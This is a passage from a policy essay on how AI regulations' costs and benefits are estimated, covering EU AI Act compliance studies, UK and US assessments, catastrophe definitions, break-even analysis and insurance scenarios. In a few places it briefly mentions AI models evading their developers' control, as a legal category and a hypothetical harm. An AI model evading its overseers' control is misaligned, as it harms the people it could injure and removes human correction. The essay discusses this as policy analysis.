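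CEPS's lower figure has weaknesses too. The reply mainly covered the cost of meeting the requirements, but many systems would also need certification, which nearly doubles the total in the original study. The business-as-usual deduction is also rather rough. Renda and colleagues assumed that it could cover at most half of the costs, applied the full half to the information technology industry, and ranked other industries by how much data they use. The deduction for transport, for example, was less than 6 percent. They then raised the overall deduction from about 9 percent of total costs in the first years to 36 percent in 2025, because companies would get used to the new rules. This learning may well make compliance cheaper, but it happens because of the rule, so it does not belong in the baseline. Keeping the deduction at 9 percent raises the estimate from €2.4 billion to almost €2.9 billion.

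The study's assumed wage of €32 an hour has a larger effect on the estimate. Most of the experts at a workshop told the researchers that this was too low for people who work on AI. Doubling it would raise the compliance cost from 17 to 31 percent of the value of the AI. The study also lists extra legal advice among the costs, but the published total doesn't include a lawyer's fee.

At the 17 percent rate, a frontier developer that spends €1 billion a year would pay €172 million for compliance, enough to employ about 2,760 people full-time at the wage used in the study. The method assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to a system's value, which may be reasonable for ordinary business software but is hard to believe for a model that costs thousands of times more.

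### Was 10 percent too low?

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Parliament to commission a substitute for the AI Act's impact assessment. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he argued that the sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy, a figure the Center for Data Innovation had also used. CEPS replied that the act covered particular applications rather than whole sectors. In education, for instance, it covered systems that assess students or decide whom to admit, but not a program that plans the timetable.

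The 35 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit. But nobody had counted the systems, and Renda and colleagues admitted that the real share was unknown and would depend on the final definition of high risk and on how companies reacted. The Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent. The estimated cost rises in proportion to the share. After the business-as-usual deduction, the high forecast gives €1.2 billion at 5 percent, €3.6 billion at 15 percent and €8.5 billion at the critics' 35 percent. The last amount is little more than a quarter of the Center's figure, but three and a half times CEPS's.

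None of these costs came due by 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What a small company would pay

The two think tanks also disagreed about small companies. Makers of high-risk systems would need a quality-management system, which is written procedures for controlling their own work. Renda and colleagues took their cost estimate from interviews with an expert on health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees and one medical device. Setting up the system and getting the first product approved would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. After that, the company would pay €71,400 a year, of which €9,000 is for an audit and €62,400 is for an employee to run the system.

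The Center for Data Innovation wrote that a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000. CEPS called this too high and guessed that the Center had added the two figures together. But CEPS's own study also adds them and gives a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450, so the Center's figure was right as the upper limit for a company that has no existing system. CEPS was right that most of the expense is not repeated for the next product, and that companies with an existing system pay less, between €117,750 and €174,800 to upgrade it and get one product approved.

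Voss went further and treated the study's upper limit as a minimum. He wrote that a quality-management system costs "at least €400,000", or 40 percent of the yearly profit of an average small or medium-sized company. Using the study's range and his profit figure of €1 million, the system would take 26 to 40 percent of profit in the first year and about 7 percent a year afterwards. That is still a lot for a small company and could keep some out of the market.

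The study makes one mistake in the other direction, overstating the cost for companies that already have a quality-management system. According to its text, these companies already pay someone to run the system, so the expense is part of business as usual. Yet its table includes the same €62,400 a year for them as for everyone else. Without that item, their yearly cost falls from €71,400 to €9,000.

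Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might stop making regulated AI to avoid the expense of compliance. The researchers correctly observed that this would lower the total compliance cost. But if the assessment does not count the value of the lost products, a rule that drives every company out of the market will appear to cost nothing. The researchers also acknowledged that waiting for certification is "a major opportunity cost", but did not estimate its monetary value.

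### The Commission's figures and its scrutineers

According to Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, the Commission left out some categories of cost when it used the study's numbers. The Center for Data Innovation, they report, was among those who did not notice that the Commission's numbers differed from the study's.

*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains two verdicts from the independent board that checks the European Commission's assessments. The first, on a draft from November 2020, was negative. The board objected that the draft did not explain how the act would fit with other planned laws, did not properly describe the options, and did not show how large the costs would be for the regulated systems. It also asked whether the act would lead to some high-risk AI being developed outside Europe, which is a question about the wider market.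 The board's complaint about costs was that it could not tell how high they were, so Voss was wrong to write that it had rejected the act because it predicted high costs.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the revised draft a positive second verdict, which let the proposal go ahead, but it still found that the Commission had neither justified its cost estimates nor given their sources. In the draft, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per application at the start and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. These amounts are well below the supporting study's €29,277 for a €170,000 unit, though an application may not be the same size as that unit. The board told the Commission to explain the difference.

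### Counting lost revenue in the UK

*Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government by the consultancy Frontier Economics, looks beyond compliance costs. It covers AI in general, not frontier AI specifically. It compares two hypothetical schemes with a baseline of no further AI rules: one in which a new central regulator oversees AI, and one in which each sector's existing regulators adapt their own rules.

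For both schemes, the consultants estimated how the value of the AI market would change if the government banned some products, if businesses reacted to compliance costs, if customers trusted AI more and if investors became less certain. They also counted the government's own costs and those of ordinary companies that build AI for themselves. Bans affected the market much more than any other measure, which suggests that an assessment that leaves out withdrawn products could miss the largest cost of a strict rule. If regulation made customers trust AI more, extra sales could offset some of the cost, although the consultants had little evidence on how customers would react.

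Frontier Economics warned that the total impact might be larger than its figures show, because they leave out lost research and the productivity of other industries that use AI. It also warned readers not to look at the figures alone. The consultants could not quantify the main benefit of regulation, preventing harm, so they described it only in words.

Revenue is also an awkward measure of cost. If a ban stops a company from selling a £100 program, its revenue falls by £100, but the customer keeps the money and the company saves what it would have spent making and supporting the program. Society loses the company's profit and any value the customer would have got above the price. That loss can be much less than £100 for a mediocre program and much more for an excellent one.

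The UK has been slow to choose a scheme. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, a proposal that resembles the first of the two schemes.

### A rare estimate for frontier developers

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that, unlike the European and British examples, applied specifically to frontier AI. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters, would have had to report every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), a comparison for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, reports that the department expected the rule to take between zero and 15 companies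 a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

This estimate covers only the first layer, and the department did not convert the hours into dollars. Even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61 an hour, the wage economists used for lawyers in an assessment of Californian privacy rules, the industry would pay about $503,000 a year, or $34,000 per company. Industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 per company, about 17 to 24 times as much. But even $815,500 is less than 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI, so the dispute over hours would probably not have changed a verdict on the rule.

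The rule seems never to have taken effect. In January 2026, O'Keefe and Frazier listed it among the Biden administration's proposals and described what it "would have required".

Rinehart also tried a new way of checking official estimates. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed in the first year to comply with the Commerce Department's rule and with two parts of California's privacy rules, which apply to thousands of ordinary businesses.

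| Hours per company in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (both models) | 400–580 (both models) |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |

Rinehart concludes that official estimates are systematically too low. For the frontier rule, though, one chatbot gave a lower figure than the department, one was close to it and one was more than three times higher. The chatbots' figures are based on what people have written about such reporting work, including many industry complaints, and not on experience of doing it. Similar training texts could also lead all three to make the same mistake. The test would be more convincing if someone tried it on older rules and compared the results with what companies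 spent. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and says they are not definitive.

Rinehart's ten-year totals also seem too high. California's economists estimated that the risk assessments would cost businesses $207 million in the first year and between $31 million and $62 million in each later year. This adds up to at most $765 million over ten years, but Rinehart's total is $4 billion to $7 billion, even after discounting. He would have got almost exactly these figures if he had used the ten-year total as the cost for each year.

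State legislatures often see a narrower number, the cost of a bill to the state itself. O'Keefe and Frazier mention an analysis for California's legislature of AB 1064, a bill on chatbots for children that the governor later vetoed. An early version included a new standards board that would have cost the state between $7.5 million and $15 million a year. That figure excludes the chatbot companies' spending. A similar fiscal note for SB 53 would include the cost of the officials who read developers' reports at the Office of Emergency Services, and one for the RAISE Act would include the cost of their counterparts in New York. Both would leave out the developers' spending on safety frameworks and security, so a legislator who saw only the note could easily conclude that the bill would cost almost nothing.

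### When the savings are counted and the losses are not

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of its digital laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI mainly concerned high-risk systems, not frontier models. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that the AI part would save businesses and public authorities between €297 million and €433 million a year.

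| Change to the AI Act | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone high-risk duties until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| End companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Simplify documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Drop registration for some exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |
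| Move some supervision from national authorities to the EU | 62 officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

Between half and three quarters of the total depends on the €1,000 per company for staff training. The Commission based this figure on little more than a small survey, in which about a third of respondents put their yearly cost between zero and €10,000. It had no earlier estimate to use, because lawmakers added the training duty after the 2021 assessment.

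The estimated saving from postponement may be too low. The same survey asked companies how much their compliance costs would rise without technical standards, and about 40 percent gave no figure. The Commission's average increase of 34 percent matches the result of counting those companies as expecting no increase. If they were counted that way, the average among companies that gave a figure would be about 57 percent.

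More seriously, the table has no column for the protection that people lose. The European Commission recognized that people would wait longer for their rights to be protected, but argued that this "appears proportionate", since companies might otherwise find the rules impossible or extremely expensive to follow. It did not estimate how many people the delay would affect or how badly. It also had no figure from 2021 to use, because the draft assessment had described the reduction in risks to safety and rights as "not quantifiable". Leaving this out made the act's benefits look smaller than they were when the Commission proposed it, and made the losses look smaller when the Commission later proposed to relax it.

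The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the Digital Omnibus. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Commission argued that the changes were technical and that there were not several options worth comparing. The think tank objects that the Commission could at least have compared the changes with leaving the law alone. It also objects that the Commission claimed to have done a cost-benefit analysis when it had only added up savings. Under the Commission's own handbook, officials should check that such savings do not reduce a rule's benefits.

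The Jacques Delors Centre gives the registration of exempt systems as an example. Companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and authorities will find those decisions harder to check without the register. If the 27 member states together needed three more officials to make up for this, at the €60,000 a year each that the Commission uses elsewhere, they would cost more than the entire saving of €148,500. The larger savings are harder to dismiss in this way. The think tank suggests that lost protection and new costs, such as those of companies that had already prepared for the old deadline, could outweigh them, but it does not estimate these losses either. Its criticism shows that the Commission has not proved its case, but not that the package does more harm than good.

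### Which layers the assessments included

| Assessment | Paperwork | Other compliance | Delayed or withdrawn products | Wider market effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, EU, 2021 | Yes | Yes | In words only | Partly, in words |
| Center for Data Innovation's €30 billion, EU, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frontier Economics, UK, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Bans | Trust and investment in numbers, trade in words |
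| Commerce Department, US, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
| European Commission, savings from the Digital Omnibus, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | In words only |

None of these assessments estimates the cost of delay. This may not matter much for the frontier laws now in force, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident does not stop a developer from releasing a model. It would matter a great deal for a rule that required government approval before release, since millions of users might have to wait for the model even if the handful of developers affected could easily afford the paperwork. An assessment that counted only compliance spending would greatly understate the difference between these two kinds of rule.

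### Will AI make compliance cheaper?

All of these estimates assume that people do most of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will take over much of it. Many duties in AI laws are computer tasks, such as testing a model for weaknesses, watching for incidents, compiling reports and writing to regulators. As AI gets better at these, complying with a given rule should get cheaper. The two lawyers generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance eases the tradeoff between regulating too early and too late.

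Under one proposal, lawmakers would pass some rules now but let them take effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a set cost. This condition is called an automatability trigger. It would help small companies most, since a large developer can more easily pay for a compliance department.

How much AI could reduce compliance costs depends on which costs a rule creates. If AI did all the administrative work in Renda and colleagues' estimate for free, compliance costs would fall from 17 to 11 percent of the system's value. To reduce them further, AI would also have to replace the security tests and the part-time employee. Some tasks will remain expensive, and O'Keefe and Frazier mention guarding a data center and training methods that rely on human feedback. They expect these remaining costs to be larger than the law professor Paul Ohm does. He has predicted that the cost of complying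 with most rules will fall almost to zero. AI could also shorten delays by making tests faster, but it cannot shorten a waiting period set by law.

For now, the evidence consists mostly of forecasts, reports from compliance staff who find AI tools useful, and claims by companies that sell those tools. A trigger also delays a rule's benefits along with its costs. A model that can run another model's safety tests without help may already be capable enough to be dangerous, so the protection could come too late. And if a cheap automated test misses dangerous behavior, the rule will cost less but also prevent less harm. An analyst who assumes that compliance will get cheaper should therefore check whether the cheaper version would still deliver the benefits counted in the assessment.

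## Which harms are counted?

An analyst can add a prevented harm to the total only after naming it, attributing it to the AI that the rule covers, estimating how likely it is with and without the rule, and giving it a monetary value. The analyst can still describe other harms in words, but they add nothing to the total.

How many harms an analyst attributes to AI can greatly change a rule's estimated benefit. Suppose criminals use frontier models to break into 40 banks a year and do $5 million of damage each time. Without those models, they would have used other tools and still broken into 30. The models are responsible for the other ten break-ins, so a rule that stops half of those prevents $25 million of harm a year. An analyst who blames the models for all 40 would credit the rule with stopping 20 break-ins and preventing $100 million of harm. An analyst who can't tell how many to blame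 on AI may well count none.

| Kind of harm | Example | Where it tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday incidents | A chatbot's bad medical advice injures one patient | Naming, because many frontier laws start at much larger losses; or probability, because nobody knows how often people ask for such advice |
| Cyber damage | Criminals use a model to rob a bank | Attribution, because they might have succeeded without it |
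| Rights violations | A hiring program rejects applicants because of their race | Value, because equal treatment has no market price |
| Diffuse social harm | Millions of people pick up one model's political bias | Attribution, because opinions have many causes |
| Catastrophe | A model helps terrorists make a biological weapon | Probability, because there are no past cases to count |

### What the laws call a catastrophe

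California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government.

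The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same floors and doesn't count a fall in share value as lost property. The floors also appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

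The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a numerical minimum for harm. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in Recital 110 include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content.

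The table below applies both definitions to invented events. The EU answers assume that the harm depends on the model's advanced capabilities.

| Would the risk of this event count? | Three state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model evades its developer's control and kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but 40 people die | No | Probably |
| A model runs a million separate scams that cost $2,000 each | No | Probably |
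| A gang directs a model step by step through a $5 billion cyberattack | Probably not | Probably |
| A model spreads discriminatory content to millions of people | No | Probably |

The scams do $2 billion of damage, twice the $1 billion minimum, but they are left out because the damage doesn't come from a single incident. The omission of the gang's attack is stranger. The state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so even a huge attack seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervises the model.

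Developers must report some smaller events. The state laws require them to report even a single injury if it results from loss of control over a model or unauthorized access to its weights. Those laws would not normally require a report on the death of a patient who followed a released model's bad advice. The EU's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers a single death, serious harm to one person's health, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

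There are good reasons for a narrow definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Other laws already deal with some of those problems, and a developer that has to look for every possible harm may not look for any well.

An assessment can also count harms below the legal floors. If SB 53 leads a developer to fix a flaw that ordinary fraudsters would have used, the prevented fraud is a benefit of the law. But the floors affect what evidence exists, because developers have most reason to test for the risks named in the law. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that he and his co-authors also adopted these floors to define a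 major AI-enabled terrorist attack, because frontier laws use them.

### Harm per what?

Even when everyday incidents are recorded, their probability is hard to estimate. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a count means little without a denominator, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. If reported incidents double in a year, the systems may have got worse, or people may be using them twice as much or reporting a larger share of incidents.

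Harm is easier to count for self-driving cars, since regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. For deepfakes, there is no agreement on whether to count the fake files, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do damage. Nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use software to manage job applications, yet nobody knows how many individual decisions AI affects.

Santoro discusses three possible denominators for healthcare. With invented numbers for a hospital where 12 patients come to harm in a year, they give very different rates:

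| Denominator | Yearly number | Harmed patients per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output of an AI system | 600,000 | 2 |
| Every decision in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation | 30,000 | 40 |
| Every patient visit during which an AI system is running | 10,000 | 120 |

The choice of denominator affects forecasts of the baseline but not this year's harm, which is 12 patients in every row. If AI outputs grow tenfold over five years while patient visits stay the same, an analyst using the rate per output would forecast 120 harmed patients a year, while one using the rate per visit would still forecast 12. A rule that prevents half of the harm would look ten times as valuable under the higher forecast.

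Even a reliable rate can't show that AI caused the harm. As Santoro notes, that would require a comparison with patients whose doctors worked without AI. For frontier models, too, we can infer little about probability from the break-ins during testing in 2026 unless we know how many similar tests ended safely. A new reporting duty will also raise the count by revealing incidents that used to stay hidden, so a careless before-and-after comparison could make a useful rule look harmful.

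### Harms without a price

When someone loses a job offer because of a biased program, an analyst can estimate the lost wages, but the loss of equal treatment is much harder to price. Kaminski argues in the 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI* that lawmakers overlook such harms when they treat the dangers of AI as risks to manage. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify, and it tends to miss other harms and the people who suffer them, who often belong to marginalized groups.

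Kaminski also argues that this approach usually assumes people will adopt a technology and then tries to fix it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. In an assessment, that assumption could rule out a ban before anyone has compared it with the alternatives. The result can look like a technical finding even though it rests on a policy decision.

EU practice partly supports Kaminski's argument. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which suits a faulty machine better than a violated right. The Commission's 2021 assessment put no number on the rights its proposal would protect. But the state frontier laws are a problem for her argument, because they deal almost entirely with catastrophe, which is one of the hardest harms to measure. Difficulty of measurement seems to explain which harms are left out of cost-benefit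 totals better than it explains which harms lawmakers choose to regulate. Kaminski also recognizes that risk regulation takes several forms, including the US environmental impact statement, which relies more on democratic oversight than on a numerical result.

Diffuse harms are even harder to count. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* lists the centralization of power and "ideological homogenisation" among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and cites a study of 14 language models which suggests that many popular systems give biased answers to political questions. Researchers can measure this bias, but to include a benefit in the total, they would also need to know how much the answers change people's beliefs, how much of that change a rule would prevent, and what preventing it is worth. A sensible analyst would report the measured bias beside the total and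 describe the rest in words.

### When AI weakens existing rules

AI can also do harm by making older regulation less effective. *Regulatory Transformation in the Age of AI* (Hadfield, Sandhu and Kolt, 2023), a brief for the Canadian research organization CIFAR, proposes a way for regulators to look for this effect. CIFAR's *Policy advice for navigating regulation in the age of AI* (2023) summarizes the brief's position that the usual focus on harms is necessary but incomplete.

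As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the method, a regulator lists the people and organizations it regulates now and asks how AI will change that list. It then does the same for its tools, such as licenses and inspections. The differences show which regulated parties and tools will matter less and what the regulator will need instead. Hadfield and colleagues call this a "regulatory impacts analysis". The name is unfortunate because the method examines the effect of AI on regulation, not the effect of a regulation.

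Medical licensing assumes that trained humans make diagnoses. If software makes them, regulators must decide whether its developers need training too and who is liable for bad advice. Nuclear regulators mostly watch a small group of plant operators, but AI could allow many more people to attack a plant's computers.

An assessment could count the existing protection that a frontier rule preserves. Suppose nuclear security rules prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, and AI-assisted attacks would reduce that to $70 million. A frontier rule that prevents half of this $30 million loss is worth $15 million a year. The analyst must not add this sum if the same attacks are already counted under cyber damage. The Canadian method consists of questions, without probabilities or values, so it helps mainly with identifying harms.

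### Should very unlikely catastrophes count?

A draft of Circular A-4, the U.S. federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, told agencies to choose a period long enough to cover all the "important" effects "likely" to result from a rule. A disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance is important but not likely, so an agency could reasonably have left it out. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, written for the Institute for Law & AI in June 2023, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) argued that both words should clearly include catastrophic and existential threats, even those of very low probability.

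They wanted this spelled out because people tend to underestimate rare and severe events, so analysts left to their own judgment would probably omit too many of them. They also wanted a full review of any rule that might raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, even if its ordinary economic effects were small, and more guidance on uncertain models, irreversible outcomes and harm to future generations.

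The case for including rare disasters is strong, because a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which is more than the expected loss from many likely harms. The proposal's weakness is that it sets no lower limit. An imaginative analyst can connect almost any rule about computers, biology or energy to some catastrophe, and a full review of each would be expensive. Any influence the comment had on the final circular ended when Trump revoked the circular in 2025.

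### How much risk must a rule remove?

When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, an analyst can turn the question around and calculate how much harm a rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. This is called break-even analysis. If the rule guards against one kind of disaster, the calculation is a single division:

Required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss from the disaster

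For a rule that costs $200 million a year, this gives:

| Loss from the disaster | Required cut, percentage points | The rule must prevent one disaster every |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20 | 5 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.02 | 5,000 years |
| $10 trillion | 0.002 | 50,000 years |

The $1 billion row matches the minimum property damage set in the state laws. A rule this expensive could hardly pay for itself by preventing disasters of that size, so the case for it depends on preventing much larger ones.

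Whether a reduction of 0.02 percentage points is large depends on the risk without the rule. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is 1 percent, the rule must remove a fiftieth of that risk to break even. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the rule must remove a fifth. At 0.01 percent, the rule can't break even, because removing the entire risk would reduce it by only 0.01 points.

The views of people who know the technology span this range and extend beyond it. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10 percent, which is about 1 percent a year if the risk is constant. The article takes a skeptical view and predicts crises that could kill people but not end civilization.

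One objection is that nobody can verify such small changes in risk. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 0.10 to 0.08 percent. The chance of avoiding a disaster for 20 years rises only from 98.0 to 98.4 percent, so we would learn almost nothing about whether the rule worked from 20 years without one. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar complaint about claims of catastrophic risk that seem precise, and urges people to examine the assumptions and the paths to disaster. The method is also easy to abuse. A supporter who multiplies the estimated loss by ten makes the required cut in risk ten times smaller, and if the loss is set at $100 trillion, even a nearly useless rule can pass.

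Defenders can reply that a break-even figure is a threshold, not a measurement. Officials have to decide either way, and those who reject the rule are also judging, without being able to verify it, that the rule would remove less risk than the threshold. It is also easier to find evidence on whether a rule removes a fifth of a risk than on whether it lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points. An analyst can check how often outside evaluators find dangerous flaws that the developer missed, and how often the developer then fixes them. If the evaluators never find any, the evaluations are unlikely to remove a fifth of the risk.

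I think this reply works for some uses of break-even analysis. The method can rule out a measure that would need to remove more risk than exists to justify its cost, and it can compare two rules that guard against the same disaster. It is weak evidence for approving a single rule, especially if the analyst reports results for only one size of loss.

The objection also limits a popular comparison with car safety. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* introduces the idea of paying for a lower risk of death with the example of airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. It applies a framework by the economist Chad Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic, and concludes that society should spend much more on AI safety than it does now. The comparison shows that paying for a small reduction in risk can be sensible. But researchers can check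 what airbags achieve against crash records, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Break-even analysis still needs a figure for the loss. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government get such figures from insurers, as it already does for terrorism.

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that insurers and the government would share extreme losses. Since 2016, it has also collected data from insurers every year. Treasury officials describe an imaginary attack in detail, and the insurers estimate the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. A contractor combines the answers and removes the companies' names. All but small insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least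 90 percent of the relevant companies respond.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service. The officials supply the coordinates of the crash and the types of buildings affected. The whole program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

An earlier paper, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explains why this might suit frontier AI. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts may not have thought of the harmful event at all, so they have nothing to assign a probability to. Writing scenarios turns unimagined disasters into imagined ones, and underwriters can then estimate their likelihood and cost. The paper's basic model comes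 from insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the expected number of disasters per year times the average loss per disaster.

In the terrorism exercise, insurers estimate only Z, the cost of a given attack, and not its likelihood. The 2026 essay mentions a modeled attack on nuclear power plants with losses above $240 billion. To break even against a disaster of that size, our $200 million rule would have to cut the yearly probability by about 0.083 percentage points. That is five sixths of a one-in-a-thousand risk, while a one-in-a-million risk is far too small to cut by that much. We can't tell from the insurers' estimates which risk we face.

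In their essay, Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. An exercise that collects only loss estimates can't do that. It would also have to collect probability estimates, as *Dark Speculation* recommends, and insurers have little past data on which to base them.

Carpenter and his co-authors do answer some other objections. One is that an AI disaster could be global or set off others, which is hard to fit into a scenario about a single crash site. They reply that insurers could reuse much of their existing work, since they already estimate the damage from large attacks that don't involve AI. They add that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. Their reply is convincing for damaged buildings and injured workers, but less so for a chain of failures across many countries, and insurance doesn't cover most violations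 of rights.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the terrorism program restored coverage insurers had stopped offering, whereas cyber insurers still sell policies and worry about too many claims at once. The market for AI insurance may come to look more like the one for terrorism, since Santoro reports that AIG and other large insurers have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims. FDD's objection concerns the government's promise to share losses, and the government could run the yearly exercise without that promise. Congress will soon have an occasion to consider this, because the terrorism program expires at the end of 2027 unless lawmakers extend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

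### Side benefits and side risks

A rule can also prevent harms it was not written to address. Security improvements meant to protect model weights may also protect customers' data, and tests for dangerous skills may reveal ordinary faults. Assessments should count these side benefits even when the harms prevented are far below the legal thresholds.

An assessment should also count the risks a rule creates, including accidents caused by extra tests. A published safety framework could help an attacker, which is one reason SB 53 allows developers to redact theirs. If a rule delays the best-protected models or raises their price, some users will probably switch to less protected models, which are easier to misuse. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

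Suppose the $200 million rule cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.03 percentage points among the developers it covers, but some users move to less protected models, which raises the chance by 0.02 points. The rule also happens to prevent $120 million of fraud a year, so it breaks even if the net reduction in disaster risk is worth the remaining $80 million of its cost.

| Effects counted | Net cut in probability, points | Cut needed, points | Does the rule pass? |
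|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect only | 0.03 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Intended effect and side risk | 0.01 | 0.02 | No |
| Intended effect, side risk and side benefit | 0.01 | 0.008 | Yes |

An analyst can make a safety rule pass or fail a cost-benefit test by choosing when to stop looking for side effects. The fairest approach is to search equally hard for side effects that favor the rule and those that count against it, but the evidence will rarely be equally good. Banks and police keep records of fraud, for example, but nobody can observe a small rise in the chance of a catastrophe.

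## Whose gains and losses are counted?

Preventing a fraud or cyberattack adds to a rule's benefits only if the would-be victim has standing, meaning that the analysis counts their gains and losses. Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts gave too little attention to who has standing. Their hard cases were foreigners, immigrants without legal status, fetuses and criminals.

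Whether criminals' gains count affects the assessment of every rule against fraud. If a scammer uses a model to steal $2,000 from a pensioner, and both have standing, meaning that their gains and losses count, the scammer's gain cancels the pensioner's loss. Little more than the pensioner's distress then remains as a harm. An analyst who counts the full $2,000 as a harm has therefore already decided to exclude the scammer's gain. Zerbe (1991) offers a reason for this in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, where he treats standing as a question of legal rights, and a thief has no right to the money.

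Legal rights are less help in deciding whether to count foreigners, whose rights depend on which country's law applies. Whittington and MacRae describe several ways a person can have standing. A developer that comments on a draft bill takes part in the decision. A customer's preferences can count through what the customer is willing to pay. A small child has no meaningful preferences about AI, but the analyst can still count the child's welfare. Others have only a representative they did not choose, who for a foreigner is usually an official.

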